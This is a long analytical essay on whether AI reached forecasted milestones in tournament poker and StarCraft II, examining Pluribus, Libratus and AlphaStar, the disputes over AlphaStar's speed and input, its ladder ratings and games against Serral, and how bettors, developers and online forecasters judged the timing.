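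The World Series also includes other forms of poker. Card Player's *Tournament Results* lists 2026 events in seven-card stud, pot-limit Omaha and Omaha eight-or-better, where the best low hand can share the pot. Pluribus could not play these games without new training. This matters only if the item covers every event and not just the Main Event, and no human champion has to meet that standard.

### AI in tournament poker since Pluribus

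Some later work has moved closer to tournaments. *SpinGPT* (2025) applies a large language model to the Spin & Go, a very fast three-player tournament. Players drop out and stacks change, as in larger tournaments, but the format is far simpler than an event with thousands of entrants.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that general-purpose chatbots could not compete with traditional poker programs. The chatbots relied on rules of thumb, got facts about the hand wrong and sometimes took actions that contradicted their own reasoning.

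TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine chatbots. Most of the models played reasonably well but had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic. No humans played, and the contest differed from a usual tournament in that a careful player was in little danger of elimination. According to tbreak, each player started with $100,000 and the big blind was $20, which is a stack of 5,000 big blinds. Newer models have since replaced o3 and its opponents, and the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would play, and weaker still for a purpose-built program.

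### How others judged the milestone

In 2020, Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, left open whether the forecast had been fulfilled. She knew that Pluribus had beaten elite professionals, including Ferguson, but the World Series includes several kinds of poker. She did not know the game well enough to say whether Omaha or stud would be difficult for a program that had mastered hold'em.

Her doubt is reasonable if the item covers the whole series, but the other games are probably not the main obstacle. Seven-card stud usually has fixed bet sizes, like limit hold'em, and Bowling and colleagues had essentially solved the two-player version of limit hold'em before the survey. Players hold more cards in pot-limit Omaha, but the size of the pot limits their bets. A stronger reason for doubt is that there has been no test with changing stacks and tournament prizes.

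Levermore marked the milestone as met in 2023. His test was whether AI had publicly achieved it by February of that year, and poker easily passes if the milestone refers to heads-up or six-player play. It fails on the literal reading, which requires a tournament win, so he must have judged the program's level of play instead.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports that three judges agreed in 2023 that Pluribus had met the milestone in 2019. He says it qualified because it beat human players at Texas hold'em, including a World Series champion. He lists the milestone among those that arrived exactly when the researchers expected.

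Beating a former champion is the weaker part of that argument. Former champions vary in skill, and Brown and Sandholm report an individual result for only one, Ferguson, whose loss could have been chance. Pluribus's winnings against the whole group of professionals are better evidence. They make 2019 a sensible date for the milestone if it is about skill at the table, but they can't show how well Pluribus would have played with a short stack when one more elimination would bring a large jump in prize money.

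## When did AI beat top StarCraft players, and did that fulfil the forecast?

In December 2018, two and a half years after the survey, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a leading StarCraft II professional 5–0. The researchers had given an even chance of success by June 2021, so their forecast was too late if beating one professional is enough. But the survey item required a program to beat the best human players at least half the time while playing from a video of the screen. The researchers gave a 90% chance that this would happen by June 2026, but no program is publicly known to have done it by early December 2026.

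### How AlphaStar learned to play

A StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. Professionals usually specialise in one race. AlphaStar first learned by imitation, predicting what a human player would do next in recorded games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version, which learned to imitate players in the top 22% from 971,000 recordings. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players.

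AlphaStar then improved by playing against versions of itself. This is harder in StarCraft than in chess, because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that only learns to beat its latest version may return to a strategy it had already abandoned. DeepMind therefore kept a league of past and present versions, and the main agents often played the ones they found hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then had to learn to fix.

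The human recordings were essential. In a simplified test, a version trained without them was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar beat its first professional opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. TLO played Protoss, although he specialises in Zerg. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, 5–0. DeepMind did not announce either result until 24 January 2019.

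DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), placed MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) put him at about 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit. Korea, where many of the best players competed, had a separate circuit. MaNa was therefore a strong professional, but not a contender for best in the world.

The matches also covered only a small part of StarCraft. All ten games took place on one map, with Protoss on both sides. TLO and MaNa faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so a weakness a player noticed in one game might be gone in the next.

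During the January broadcast, MaNa played an eleventh version live and beat it. The earlier versions could see the whole map at once, except for areas under the fog of war, but this one had to move a camera around, as people do. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a post on a StarCraft forum, says MaNa won by scouting carefully and building an overpowering army of Immortals, a heavy ground unit, while repeatedly threatening AlphaStar's base with units from a flying transport. People who replied to the post noticed that AlphaStar never countered these threats effectively.

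One reply objected to the headline. The version with the full view had won all ten of its games, and the version with a camera had lost its only game. But that single game can't show how much the camera mattered, because the camera version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa reports that the agents that played TLO, which had trained for about as long as the camera version, lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

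DeepMind estimated that the camera made little difference, because the new version was rated above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard. But that rating came from games between programs, and few of those programs may have tried anything like MaNa's harassment.

### The dispute over speed and vision

Most complaints about the December matches concerned speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose rapid-fire keyboard shortcuts inflated his figure. AlphaStar also took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, the company added a note to its post conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

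Korzekwa's study of the game recordings shows why bursts of speed matter more than average speed. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds and MaNa at 615. MaNa reached his peak early, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while steering its units around danger, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifting others off the ground to disable them.

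Korzekwa then looked at 15 recordings of professionals playing each other. Their speed in combat usually peaked at around 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM), and he found no clear case above 400 to 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was never much below 500 in its wins over MaNa. At 500 APM, a player gives about 42 precise orders in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 at the professionals' usual peaks.

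These figures are rough, because Korzekwa judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he says he is not an expert on the game. But he looked for players known for their speed, which should if anything make the human figures too high. He concludes convincingly that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the matches. His view that speed was probably the main reason it won is harder to establish. Speed alone had not been enough for earlier bots, even though some issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, as Vinyals and colleagues note.

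The other complaint was about what AlphaStar could see. The game sent it a list of visible units with their positions, health and other attributes instead of a picture, and it gave orders by naming units and coordinates. A human player has to look at the right part of the map, recognise what is there and click on it accurately.

The restricted camera removed only part of this advantage, but even that weakened play. In a test of versions trained only by imitation, the one without the restricted camera beat the game's "elite" computer opponent 96% of the time, and the one with it won 87% of the time.

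The second complaint matters more than the first for the survey item, which sets no limit on speed but requires video input. No version of AlphaStar played from video. It also learned from replay files of human games, although Fortune mistakenly reported that it learned from videos. Replay files list the players' commands, and the game software turned these into the same kind of unit data that AlphaStar received when playing.

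### Grandmaster rank

DeepMind's next version had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that each of these actions could count as up to three on the game's own actions-per-minute (APM) counter. The new version averaged roughly 180 to 210 effective actions a minute, depending on the race it played. That was slightly more than human players averaged, but its peak rates were well below theirs.

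TLO said that the program's control no longer felt superhuman. He had advised DeepMind on the limits and is an author of the paper, so he wasn't an independent judge. But Korzekwa's observations support him. In the recordings Korzekwa looked at, from people who believed they had played the new version, the program's speed never went above 380 actions per minute, and the peaks came outside combat.

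In July 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play on the European server of Battle.net, the game's official online service. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, and its opponents had agreed to take part but weren't told when they were facing it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some players worked it out anyway, after noticing three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind cut that round of testing short and used more accounts for the final version.

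The final version of AlphaStar had trained for 44 days. It played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Battle.net rates players based on their results and the strength of their opponents. AlphaStar's ratings put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server, and at the level of Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Players above it in Europe | Expected win rate against TLO |
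|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | About 60 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | About 130 | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | About 220 | 19% |

The last two columns are calculations from the paper's figures. The expected win rates use Blizzard's rating model, in which a player with rating *r* beats an opponent with rating *s* with probability

P(win) = Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568)

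where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal ratings give 50%. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's own rating at 6,334 from his 200 most recent games. The Grandmaster version of AlphaStar was therefore probably no better than the player its predecessor had beaten 5–0, now that he could use his own race and it had to respect stricter limits.

AlphaStar would have needed a rating as high as the best players' to beat them half the time. Under the model, for example, it would have a 10% chance of beating an opponent rated 7,000 when playing Protoss and a 2% chance when playing Zerg. With only 30 games per race, each rating could easily be a couple of hundred points too high or too low, but an error of that size would not explain a gap of more than 700 points.

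Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, estimated at a press briefing that 50 to 100 players worldwide could still beat AlphaStar, according to Fortune. This fits the Protoss result in Europe but looks too low for the other two races, especially since it was meant to include the strong players in Korea. Even so, the estimate is good evidence that AlphaStar fell short of the survey's standard, because it came from DeepMind itself.

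Anonymity probably helped AlphaStar too. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure how well it would cope with opponents who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. Korzekwa found some in the recordings that players shared, where the suspected AlphaStar accounts blocked themselves into their own base with buildings and stuck to tactics that weren't working. MaNa said in the October announcement that, as a professional, he could still spot weaknesses.

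Churchill, who had said in 2017 that bots weren't close to the top professionals, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft AI to date but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

### The games against Serral

In November 2019, a few days after the paper came out, AlphaStar played Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. Accounts of the result differ. A spectator who wrote a detailed account reported that AlphaStar won four games out of five, while Levermore, writing in 2023, mentions two out of three.

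If AlphaStar was as good as either score suggests, it met the survey's 50% standard against one of the best players in the world. But Serral played without warming up and without his own equipment, a serious handicap in a game that depends on hundreds of fast, practised movements a minute. Another player who faced AlphaStar at the event under similar conditions reportedly won seven games out of ten.

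There were also very few games. A program that would win only 40% of its games against Serral in the long run would still have about a 9% chance of winning at least four out of five, and about a 35% chance of winning at least two out of three.

The spectator's description suggests that AlphaStar still had weaknesses that a prepared opponent could exploit. It won three of the five games as Protoss, its best race, with excellent control of its units, but it left gaps between its buildings that enemy units could get through. It won one game as Zerg with an early attack that narrowly succeeded. In the game it lost, as Terran, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to more powerful ones.

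These games are a reason to think that AlphaStar was closer to the top than its ladder rating suggests, but they are not enough to show that it could beat the best players at least half the time. Showing that would take a longer series against several leading players who used their own equipment and had time to prepare.

### Later StarCraft II systems

As of late 2026, neither AlphaStar nor any other program seems to have played such a series. *TStarBot-X* (2020) presents a system that needed far less computing power than AlphaStar and could "play competitively with expert human players". Its developers tested it against players from Grandmaster and from Master, the league below. That is a strong result for a system using less computing power, but it falls short of beating the best players in the world.

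Later reviews still treat AlphaStar as the landmark. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites three projects, from 2020, 2021 and 2024, that improved on AlphaStar's league training, but still lists AlphaStar as the dominant program in one-against-one play. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) also credits AlphaStar with the milestone of defeating professionals. Reviews like these can miss results, and newer systems may have beaten individual professionals. But a convincing victory over the world's best players would have been major news, particularly if the program took its input from the screen.

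### The forecast under three readings

For StarCraft, the researchers' 10%, 50% and 90% dates were June 2018, June 2021 and June 2026.

| Reading | First public success | Years after 1 June 2016 | Feasible by the survey's definition | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a professional | AlphaStar against MaNa, 19 December 2018 | 2.6 | By about December 2017 | Too late |
| Beat the very best players at least half the time | None established by early December 2026 | More than 10.5 | Unknown | Too early, if only public success counts |
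| Do the same from a video of the screen | None known by early December 2026 | More than 10.5 | Unknown | Too early, if only public success counts |

On the first reading, AlphaStar's win came after the 10% date and about two and a half years before the 50% date, which is early but not shocking. The error looks larger if we go by when the task became feasible, which was about December 2017 at the latest, half a year before the 10% date.

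This reading overstates AlphaStar's achievement, because MaNa was not one of the best human players by any strict standard. AlphaStar's win over TLO is even weaker evidence that it could beat top players, since TLO wasn't playing his usual race.

The second reading applies "best" strictly but leaves out the video condition. The result then depends heavily on whether the BlizzCon games are sufficient. If they are, AI reached the milestone in November 2019, 3.4 years after the survey, and the forecast was again too late. If they are not, no program has publicly reached it yet, and the forecast was too early. The evidence better supports the view that they are not sufficient, because the 90 ranked games were played under more normal conditions and suggest that the program was clearly below the top level.

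The third reading is what respondents saw. Korzekwa applied it in September 2019, when he wrote that the item had not yet resolved because AlphaStar didn't play from video. He still considered the 2021 date reasonable then.

On both stricter readings, the 50% date passed five and a half years ago and the 90% date six months ago. The definition of feasible allows an extra year, so a winning program announced before June 2027 would still meet the 90% date, but not the 50% date.

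The researchers who got the fixed-years question did better. They gave a 30% chance that StarCraft would still be out of reach in June 2026, so by their forecast the lack of a win is only mildly surprising.

### Could a lab have done it?

The test so far has been whether an AI publicly succeeded, but respondents predicted what a top lab could do if it chose to. People who scored the forecast have disagreed about how much this difference matters.

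Levermore at first marked the milestone as met. Alexander objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that he had seen no further progress since 2019. Levermore was persuaded that "the best" should probably mean the very best and changed his verdict to not met. Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. He argued that DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down to make the games interesting, and that the item doesn't clearly require this. He saw no reason why such a program couldn't beat the best humans if its speed weren't limited, and he thought a lab could add a separate program to read the units off the screen.

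The first half of that argument has some support. The faster version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games in December 2018. The final version's main agents got steadily stronger over 44 days of training and were still improving when it stopped. Between day 27 and day 44, AlphaStar rose from the top 0.5% of players to the top 0.15%. More training and fewer limits might have taken it further.

Lifting the limits on how fast a program can act doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with different speed limits in a simplified setting and rated them against a set of test programs. The version with the normal limit scored 1,540. Doubling the limit lowered the score to 1,411, and removing it lowered the score to 1,392. By the paper's formula for these ratings, the version with the normal limit would beat the unlimited one about 59% of the time. Vinyals and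 colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have learned finer control of units in battle instead of a wider range of strategies.

This result doesn't settle the matter either, because the test covered only one map and one matchup, Protoss against Protoss, with limited training and programs as opponents. Humans might struggle more than programs against an attacker that never misclicks and can fight in three places at once, but they are also better at noticing a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. The loss to MaNa and the Terran game against Serral suggest that AlphaStar's main problem was having weaknesses that humans could exploit, and extra speed would only partly make up for them.

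A program that plays from the screen is harder to assess, because DeepMind didn't publish a test of AlphaStar playing from images. The program would have to recognise small, overlapping units many times a second, and mistakes or delays would affect its play. Levermore reads the item as restricting only what a program receives while it plays, so it could still train on replay files instead of learning everything from video. In 2019, Korzekwa had the impression from talking to people who knew more about machine learning that playing from the screen was not out of reach. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so reading the screen is probably a smaller obstacle today than beating the champions.

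The main reason for doubt is that nobody with DeepMind's resources seems to have kept trying. Scientific American reported in October 2019 that the company considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar hadn't beaten the world's best player, as AI had in chess and Go. David Silver, the project's other leader, said the lab might stop there instead of trying to match the very best players. We therefore can't tell from seven years without a win whether the task was too hard or no longer interested researchers.

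The way the project ended gives a hint about 2019. DeepMind had worked on StarCraft II for about three years, and a clear win over the world champion would have brought it the kind of attention that AlphaGo did. It would have had a strong reason to continue if it had expected to win after a few more weeks of training. Its decision to stop suggests that closing the remaining gap looked likely to take substantial resources, though perhaps it was not impossible within a year.

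AlphaStar's final training run used 384 of Google's specialised chips, and leading labs now have far more computing power and better methods. One of them could probably build a program that beats today's best players, and quite possibly could have done so by 2021 or 2022, when the surveyed researchers expected it. Without an attempt, we can call the forecast too early only if we treat it as a prediction of what labs would publicly achieve, which is not quite what the researchers were asked to predict.

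## What did players, bookmakers, developers and online forecasters expect?

Before AI first beat professionals at poker and StarCraft, most people who followed the games expected it to take longer than it did. In January 2017, betting sites gave Libratus at most a one-in-five chance of beating its four opponents. Forecasters on Metaculus expected an "impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional about half a year later than it happened. After AlphaStar won its first matches, several forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting a program to beat the very best players within a year or two. No program is publicly known to have done so.

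Players, bookmakers, developers and online forecasters had advantages over the researchers who answered the 2016 survey. They made their forecasts later, many of them knew the games well, and some had money or a reputation at stake. But few of them named both a date and a probability, so most of their statements show only a general mood.

### The odds on Libratus

Libratus began its match on 11 January 2017. That day Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, reported that international betting sites were offering odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against it. At odds of *a* to 1 against, a bettor who stakes $1 on the program gains *a* dollars if it wins and loses the $1 if it doesn't. The bet breaks even on average when the chance of a win is

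*p* = 1 / (*a* + 1)

Odds of 4-to-1 correspond to a 20% chance, and 5-to-1 to about 17%. The bookmakers probably thought the true chance was slightly lower, because they set odds that leave them a profit. For example, if a site offered 4-to-1 on Libratus and 1-to-6 on the humans, the corresponding chances would be 20% and 86%, which add up to 106%. Scaling both down to a total of 100% leaves Libratus with 19%.

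The exact odds come from Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, who made Libratus and whose win looks more impressive if few people expected it. But Darrow also wrote that oddsmakers favoured the humans (*In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*, 2017), so the humans probably were the favourites.

Bettors had sensible reasons to favour the professionals. Claudico had lost to professionals less than two years earlier. Sandholm and Brown's programs had won the last two annual computer poker contests, but only against other programs, which were easy to exploit. DeepStack had beaten professionals in December, but those players weren't heads-up specialists.

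The odds moved once play began. In December 2018, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, Sandholm recalled that the betting sites still had the match at 50-50 after Libratus had won three days in a row. He took this as a sign that people have too much faith in other people.

A rough calculation suggests that the bettors were cautious but not unreasonable. A bettor might have assumed that Libratus was either behind the professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, as Claudico had been, or ahead by the same amount. Judging by how much luck affected the full match, a program with that lead would win about 69% of days, and one that far behind would win about 31%. The stronger program would therefore win three days in a row about 33% of the time and the weaker one about 3%, which makes the run nearly 12 times as likely if Libratus was the stronger program. A bettor who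 initially gave Libratus a 17% to 20% chance should then have raised it to about 70% to 75%. Someone who also allowed for a nearly even match would have raised it less.

The humans recovered for a while and had nearly drawn level around day six, according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). Jason Les, one of the four players, recalled, "We were feeling really confident!"

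By the eighth day, people were betting on which of the four professionals would lose the least. Libratus led by $459,154 at the end of day nine, after 49,240 of the 120,000 hands (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). The professionals could still have overcome that lead, since winning at the same rate as they had against Claudico would have gained them about $644,000 over the remaining hands. Bettors who treated the result as settled must have been confident that Libratus was much stronger than Claudico.

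### What the poker players said

Libratus's opponents sounded less certain than the betting sites. "I don't know what to expect," Les said on the opening day. Les, who had also played Claudico, compared Libratus to someone who had practised in Antarctica for years and was only now starting to play other people. He told Motherboard (2017) that there was nothing to observe or study beforehand.

Les also said in TribLive's *Rematch of brains vs poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*, "It means something to me to know that a computer cannot defeat us." Once the match was under way, Jimmy Chou told Spice and Allen that he and his colleagues had underestimated Libratus at first. None of the four seems to have named a probability, but Chou's admission suggests that they had expected to win.

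Doyle Brunson, a former World Series Main Event champion, is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* as saying that no computer would ever play "World-Class Poker" because "It's a people game." As a forecast of playing strength, this was wrong, since Libratus and Pluribus beat top professionals.

Mowshowitz interprets the claim more charitably, as meaning that a computer might play better poker than any human and still earn less. Much of a professional's income depends on reading weak players, exploiting their mistakes and persuading them to stay in a game they are losing. Mowshowitz expects Brunson to be wrong about that too in the long run. Nobody has tested this version of the claim, because the matches against Libratus and Pluribus used strong professionals who had agreed to play a set number of hands.

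### What Libratus's makers said

Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that when he began working on poker 12 years before the match, he never imagined a computer would beat the best players, "At least not in my lifetime."

By January 2017 his view had changed. Almost two years later, he said on the podcast that he had thought Libratus had "about a 50 50 shot". He knew it was much stronger than Claudico, but also that a program's level against top humans is hard to judge until it plays them. People who know how an event turned out tend to remember having been more confident than they were, but his recollection fits what he said at the time, when he described Libratus as two generations ahead of Claudico without predicting that it would win.

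After the match, Brown told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Bot makes poker pros fold*, "Nobody expected this, not even us." He was talking about how quickly programs had improved and how large the margin was. Someone who gave a program an even chance of winning could still be surprised when it won easily.

Sandholm explained the long odds by saying that people who have watched top players find it hard to believe a program could beat them. That may be part of the reason, but his team could also test Libratus as often as it liked, while outsiders had never seen it play. A careful bettor could therefore reasonably have given it a lower chance than its makers did.

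The two developers were vaguer about other games. At the start of the match, Sandholm called heads-up no-limit poker "the last frontier for the foreseeable future". In December 2017, Sandholm and Brown answered readers' questions and named StarCraft and Dota 2, another fast-moving computer game, as possible next steps for their line of research (Sandholm and Brown, 2017, *Science AMA Series*). They guessed that this research would spread to all games with hidden information in "10-15 years", or between 2027 and 2032.

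AlphaStar beat its first professional a year after that answer. This doesn't contradict the guess, which covered every game of this kind, and AlphaStar used different methods. But it shows that a forecast about one line of research can be a poor guide to when somebody will succeed using other methods.

### StarCraft before AlphaStar

Few people in StarCraft expected AI to beat a professional soon. Lim Yo-hwan, a former champion known as BoxeR, said AI would not beat humans at the game. In 2017 the Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots 4–0 at Sejong University, as MIT Technology Review reported. Churchill said the same year that bots weren't even close to the top professionals.

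Song's win was good evidence that professionals were far ahead of the bots of the day, but much weaker evidence about how long they would stay ahead. None of the four bots was DeepMind's. Churchill was also accurately describing the present. His description becomes a mistaken forecast only if a listener assumes that a large gap must take many years to close.

Fans disagreed about how soon AI would beat StarCraft professionals. In an online discussion in December 2017, one thought it wouldn't be worth checking for significant progress for at least two years, and others were arguing about whether AI would need five to ten years. Another was surprised that it hadn't happened already, since a program had just beaten strong professionals in a restricted form of Dota 2 after two weeks of training. Someone else pointed out that Go programmers had talked of a decade or more shortly before AlphaGo.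 AI first beat a StarCraft II professional a year after the discussion.

Even the people building AlphaStar were cautious in public. In March 2018 Vinyals said the team was making progress but he didn't know whether its program could beat the best humans. On 3 November he showed videos of the program learning the game, including a win against the hardest built-in opponent. When someone asked whether it could already play professionals, he replied, "For us, it's still a bit early in the research." AlphaStar beat TLO 39 days later. Korzekwa's timeline includes both of Vinyals's statements.

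Vinyals may have been right about that day. The agents that played TLO had trained for only about a week, so they probably didn't exist yet in early November. His remark in March was about the best human players, and the later results support his doubt. A lab also has good reason not to promise a win it might fail to deliver, so his caution is weak evidence of the probability he would have given in private. But anyone relying on public statements would have had no warning of how soon the win would come.

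### Two forecasts from January 2017

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage was one of the few people to publish probabilities early. In a blog post on 4 January 2017, a week before the Libratus match, he gave a 60% chance that one of the three best bots in that year's annual StarCraft competition would use deep learning. Deep learning was the method behind AlphaGo, but it had played little part in StarCraft contests. He also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018.

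The first prediction narrowly failed. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reported that the best bot that used deep learning came fourth. The winner was a hobbyist's program that attacked early in every game. Brundage noted that deep learning had made progress on smaller parts of StarCraft, so the prediction could have been true on a looser reading, but he judged it by the measure he had named.

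The second prediction came true less than three weeks before its deadline, when AlphaStar beat TLO. But DeepMind kept its December wins secret until late January, so anyone who checked on New Year's Day would have judged the prediction false. Brundage had turned it into a bet by then, and the outcome of such a bet can depend on whether the two sides use the date of the match or the date of its announcement. His wording, that a professional would be "beaten" by the end of 2018, fits the date of the match better.

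Brundage gave an even chance by the end of 2018, so his median was within days of the event. No other dated forecast described here came as close, but some luck was probably involved. He wrote that he included this forecast partly because it was more interesting than some of his others, and that the result might still depend on breakthroughs that were a long way off.

His other forecasts for 2017 were less accurate. He gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The StarCraft competition forecast scored 0.6² = 0.36, worse than a 50% forecast would have. His published sum seems to include one forecast that he had decided to leave out. Without it, his overall score is 0.21.

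Brundage observed that all his errors overestimated progress. He attributed some of them to trusting a few optimistic experts and to general excitement about certain fields. He also warned that the pattern came partly from how the questions were framed. For example, his StarCraft competition forecast could only be wrong if progress was too slow. If deep learning bots had taken all three top places, the forecast would have been right even if he had expected only one to place that high.

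### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus combines forecasts from its users. Its question about achievements like AlphaStar's, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, attracted 258 forecasters. Their median date was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins.

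The crowd's forecast was therefore about six and a half months too late, or almost eight if the date of MaNa's defeat counts. The event came five days before the start of the forecast's middle half, so the forecasters had given it a little under a 25% chance of coming so early. That made it a modest surprise, about as surprising as a Libratus win at 4-to-1 odds.

These dates probably describe the crowd's forecast from shortly before the question closed, which makes the small error less impressive. Forecasters can change their answers as news arrives, and someone who said "mid-2018" in 2016 would have had to choose a later date by January 2019. A median only half a year from the event therefore doesn't show that the crowd was nearly right two years earlier. The crowd also scored better on Metaculus than a forecast that treats all dates in the question's range as equally likely, but such a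 forecast is easy to beat.

### Forecasts made after AlphaStar's first wins

In January and February 2019, Korzekwa polled his Facebook friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group, and got 20 usable responses. On average, respondents rated their knowledge of both StarCraft II and AI at just under 5 out of 10.

He asked whether they had expected to see AlphaStar's level of play by then. Eight had expected it at about that time, seven later and one earlier, and the other four had no expectation. On average, weighted by expertise, respondents had expected it nine months later than it came.

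But the respondents already knew the result, which makes their answers much weaker evidence than a forecast. Knowing that something has happened makes it seem more predictable, so some of the eight may not have expected it in 2018. Korzekwa also suspects that some people began to expect it sooner after hearing in 2016 that DeepMind was working on the game. The surveyed researchers did not have that news when they answered.

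The poll's question about the future doesn't have this problem. Korzekwa asked how long it would be until the public saw a program that received only the pixels on the screen, had human-level speed and reactions, and was "very clearly better than the best humans". The median answer was two years, or early 2021. The expertise-weighted average was a little under four years, because two people expected a much longer wait. No program is known to have met this standard by early December 2026, so the median is already off by almost six years.

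Korzekwa cautions that he didn't word the forecasting questions carefully enough to support strong conclusions, and 20 acquaintances are not a representative sample. Still, this question is clearer than the 2016 survey item in that it limits the program's speed. It also sets a higher standard, because the program must be clearly better than the best players rather than just beat them half the time. Yet the poll's median date was a few months earlier than the June 2021 date from the survey's fixed-probability group. The respondents had just seen ten straight wins over professionals, and many seem to have thought that only details remained to be worked out.

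In February 2019, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan made two predictions, which he later reviewed in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019). If DeepMind added no new restriction except removing the full-map view, he expected AlphaStar to be able to beat any professional within a year, in a best-of-five series with any matchup and any maps. If DeepMind also limited AlphaStar's speed, he thought this less likely but still gave it more than 50%.

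DeepMind did limit the speed, so the first prediction was never tested. In July, when the company announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously online, Irpan wrote that he expected it to "beat everyone in blind games by this point." He later called this "decidedly wrong". He thought he had mistakenly assumed that DeepMind only announced things it was already sure of.

Irpan read confidence into the July announcement, and his forecast was too early. An outsider who took Vinyals's cautious remark in November 2018 as a sign of slow progress would have made the opposite error. In both cases, the company's public behaviour was a poor guide to how strong its program was.

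In November 2019, after AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, Irpan lowered his remaining forecast from about 55% to about 45%. He had not yet read the paper, and its results suggest that he should have gone much lower. AlphaStar's best version had about a 10% chance of winning a single game against an opponent rated 7,000, so it would win a best-of-five series less than 1% of the time. It would have needed to improve greatly in about three months.

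Irpan made his revised forecast of 45% conditional on DeepMind continuing to work on AlphaStar, and said he had lost track of whether it was. DeepMind had already described the challenge as complete, so the revised forecast may be void rather than wrong. His February forecast of more than 50% had no such condition and was too early.

Metaculus users took up a similar question the same month, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players*. The user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 wrote the question, which opened on 17 November 2019 and drew 154 forecasters. It closed on 30 November 2023 without such a win. AlphaStar had played Serral about two weeks before the question opened, so those games presumably didn't count.

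The crowd's final answer, a date after 30 November 2023, was correct but uninformative, because by the question's last days everyone could see that no program had beaten a top-ten player. The four years without such a win are more useful as a check on other people's forecasts. They count against Irpan's expectation that a program would be able to beat any professional by February 2020, since that program could certainly have beaten someone in the top ten.

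### Who was too early and who was too late?

The table lists the forecasts that have a date or a probability. A forecast counts as too late if it put a low probability on something that happened, and as too early if it put a high probability on something that didn't happen in time.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting sites | January 2017 | 17% to 20% that Libratus wins | It won | Too late |
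| Sandholm | January 2017, as recalled in 2018 | About 50% that Libratus wins | It won | Roughly right |
| Brundage | January 2017 | 60% that a top-three StarCraft bot uses deep learning in 2017 | The best one came fourth | Slightly too early |
| Brundage | January 2017 | 50% that AI beats a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 | December 2018 | Almost exact |
| Metaculus | By January 2019 | Median of August 2019 for an impressive StarCraft II win | Announced January 2019 | About half a year too late |
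| Irpan | February 2019 | Over 50% that a speed-limited AlphaStar can beat any professional within a year | Not achieved | Too early |
| Korzekwa's respondents | Early 2019 | Median of early 2021 for a program clearly better than the best players, using only the screen | None known by December 2026 | Almost six years too early |

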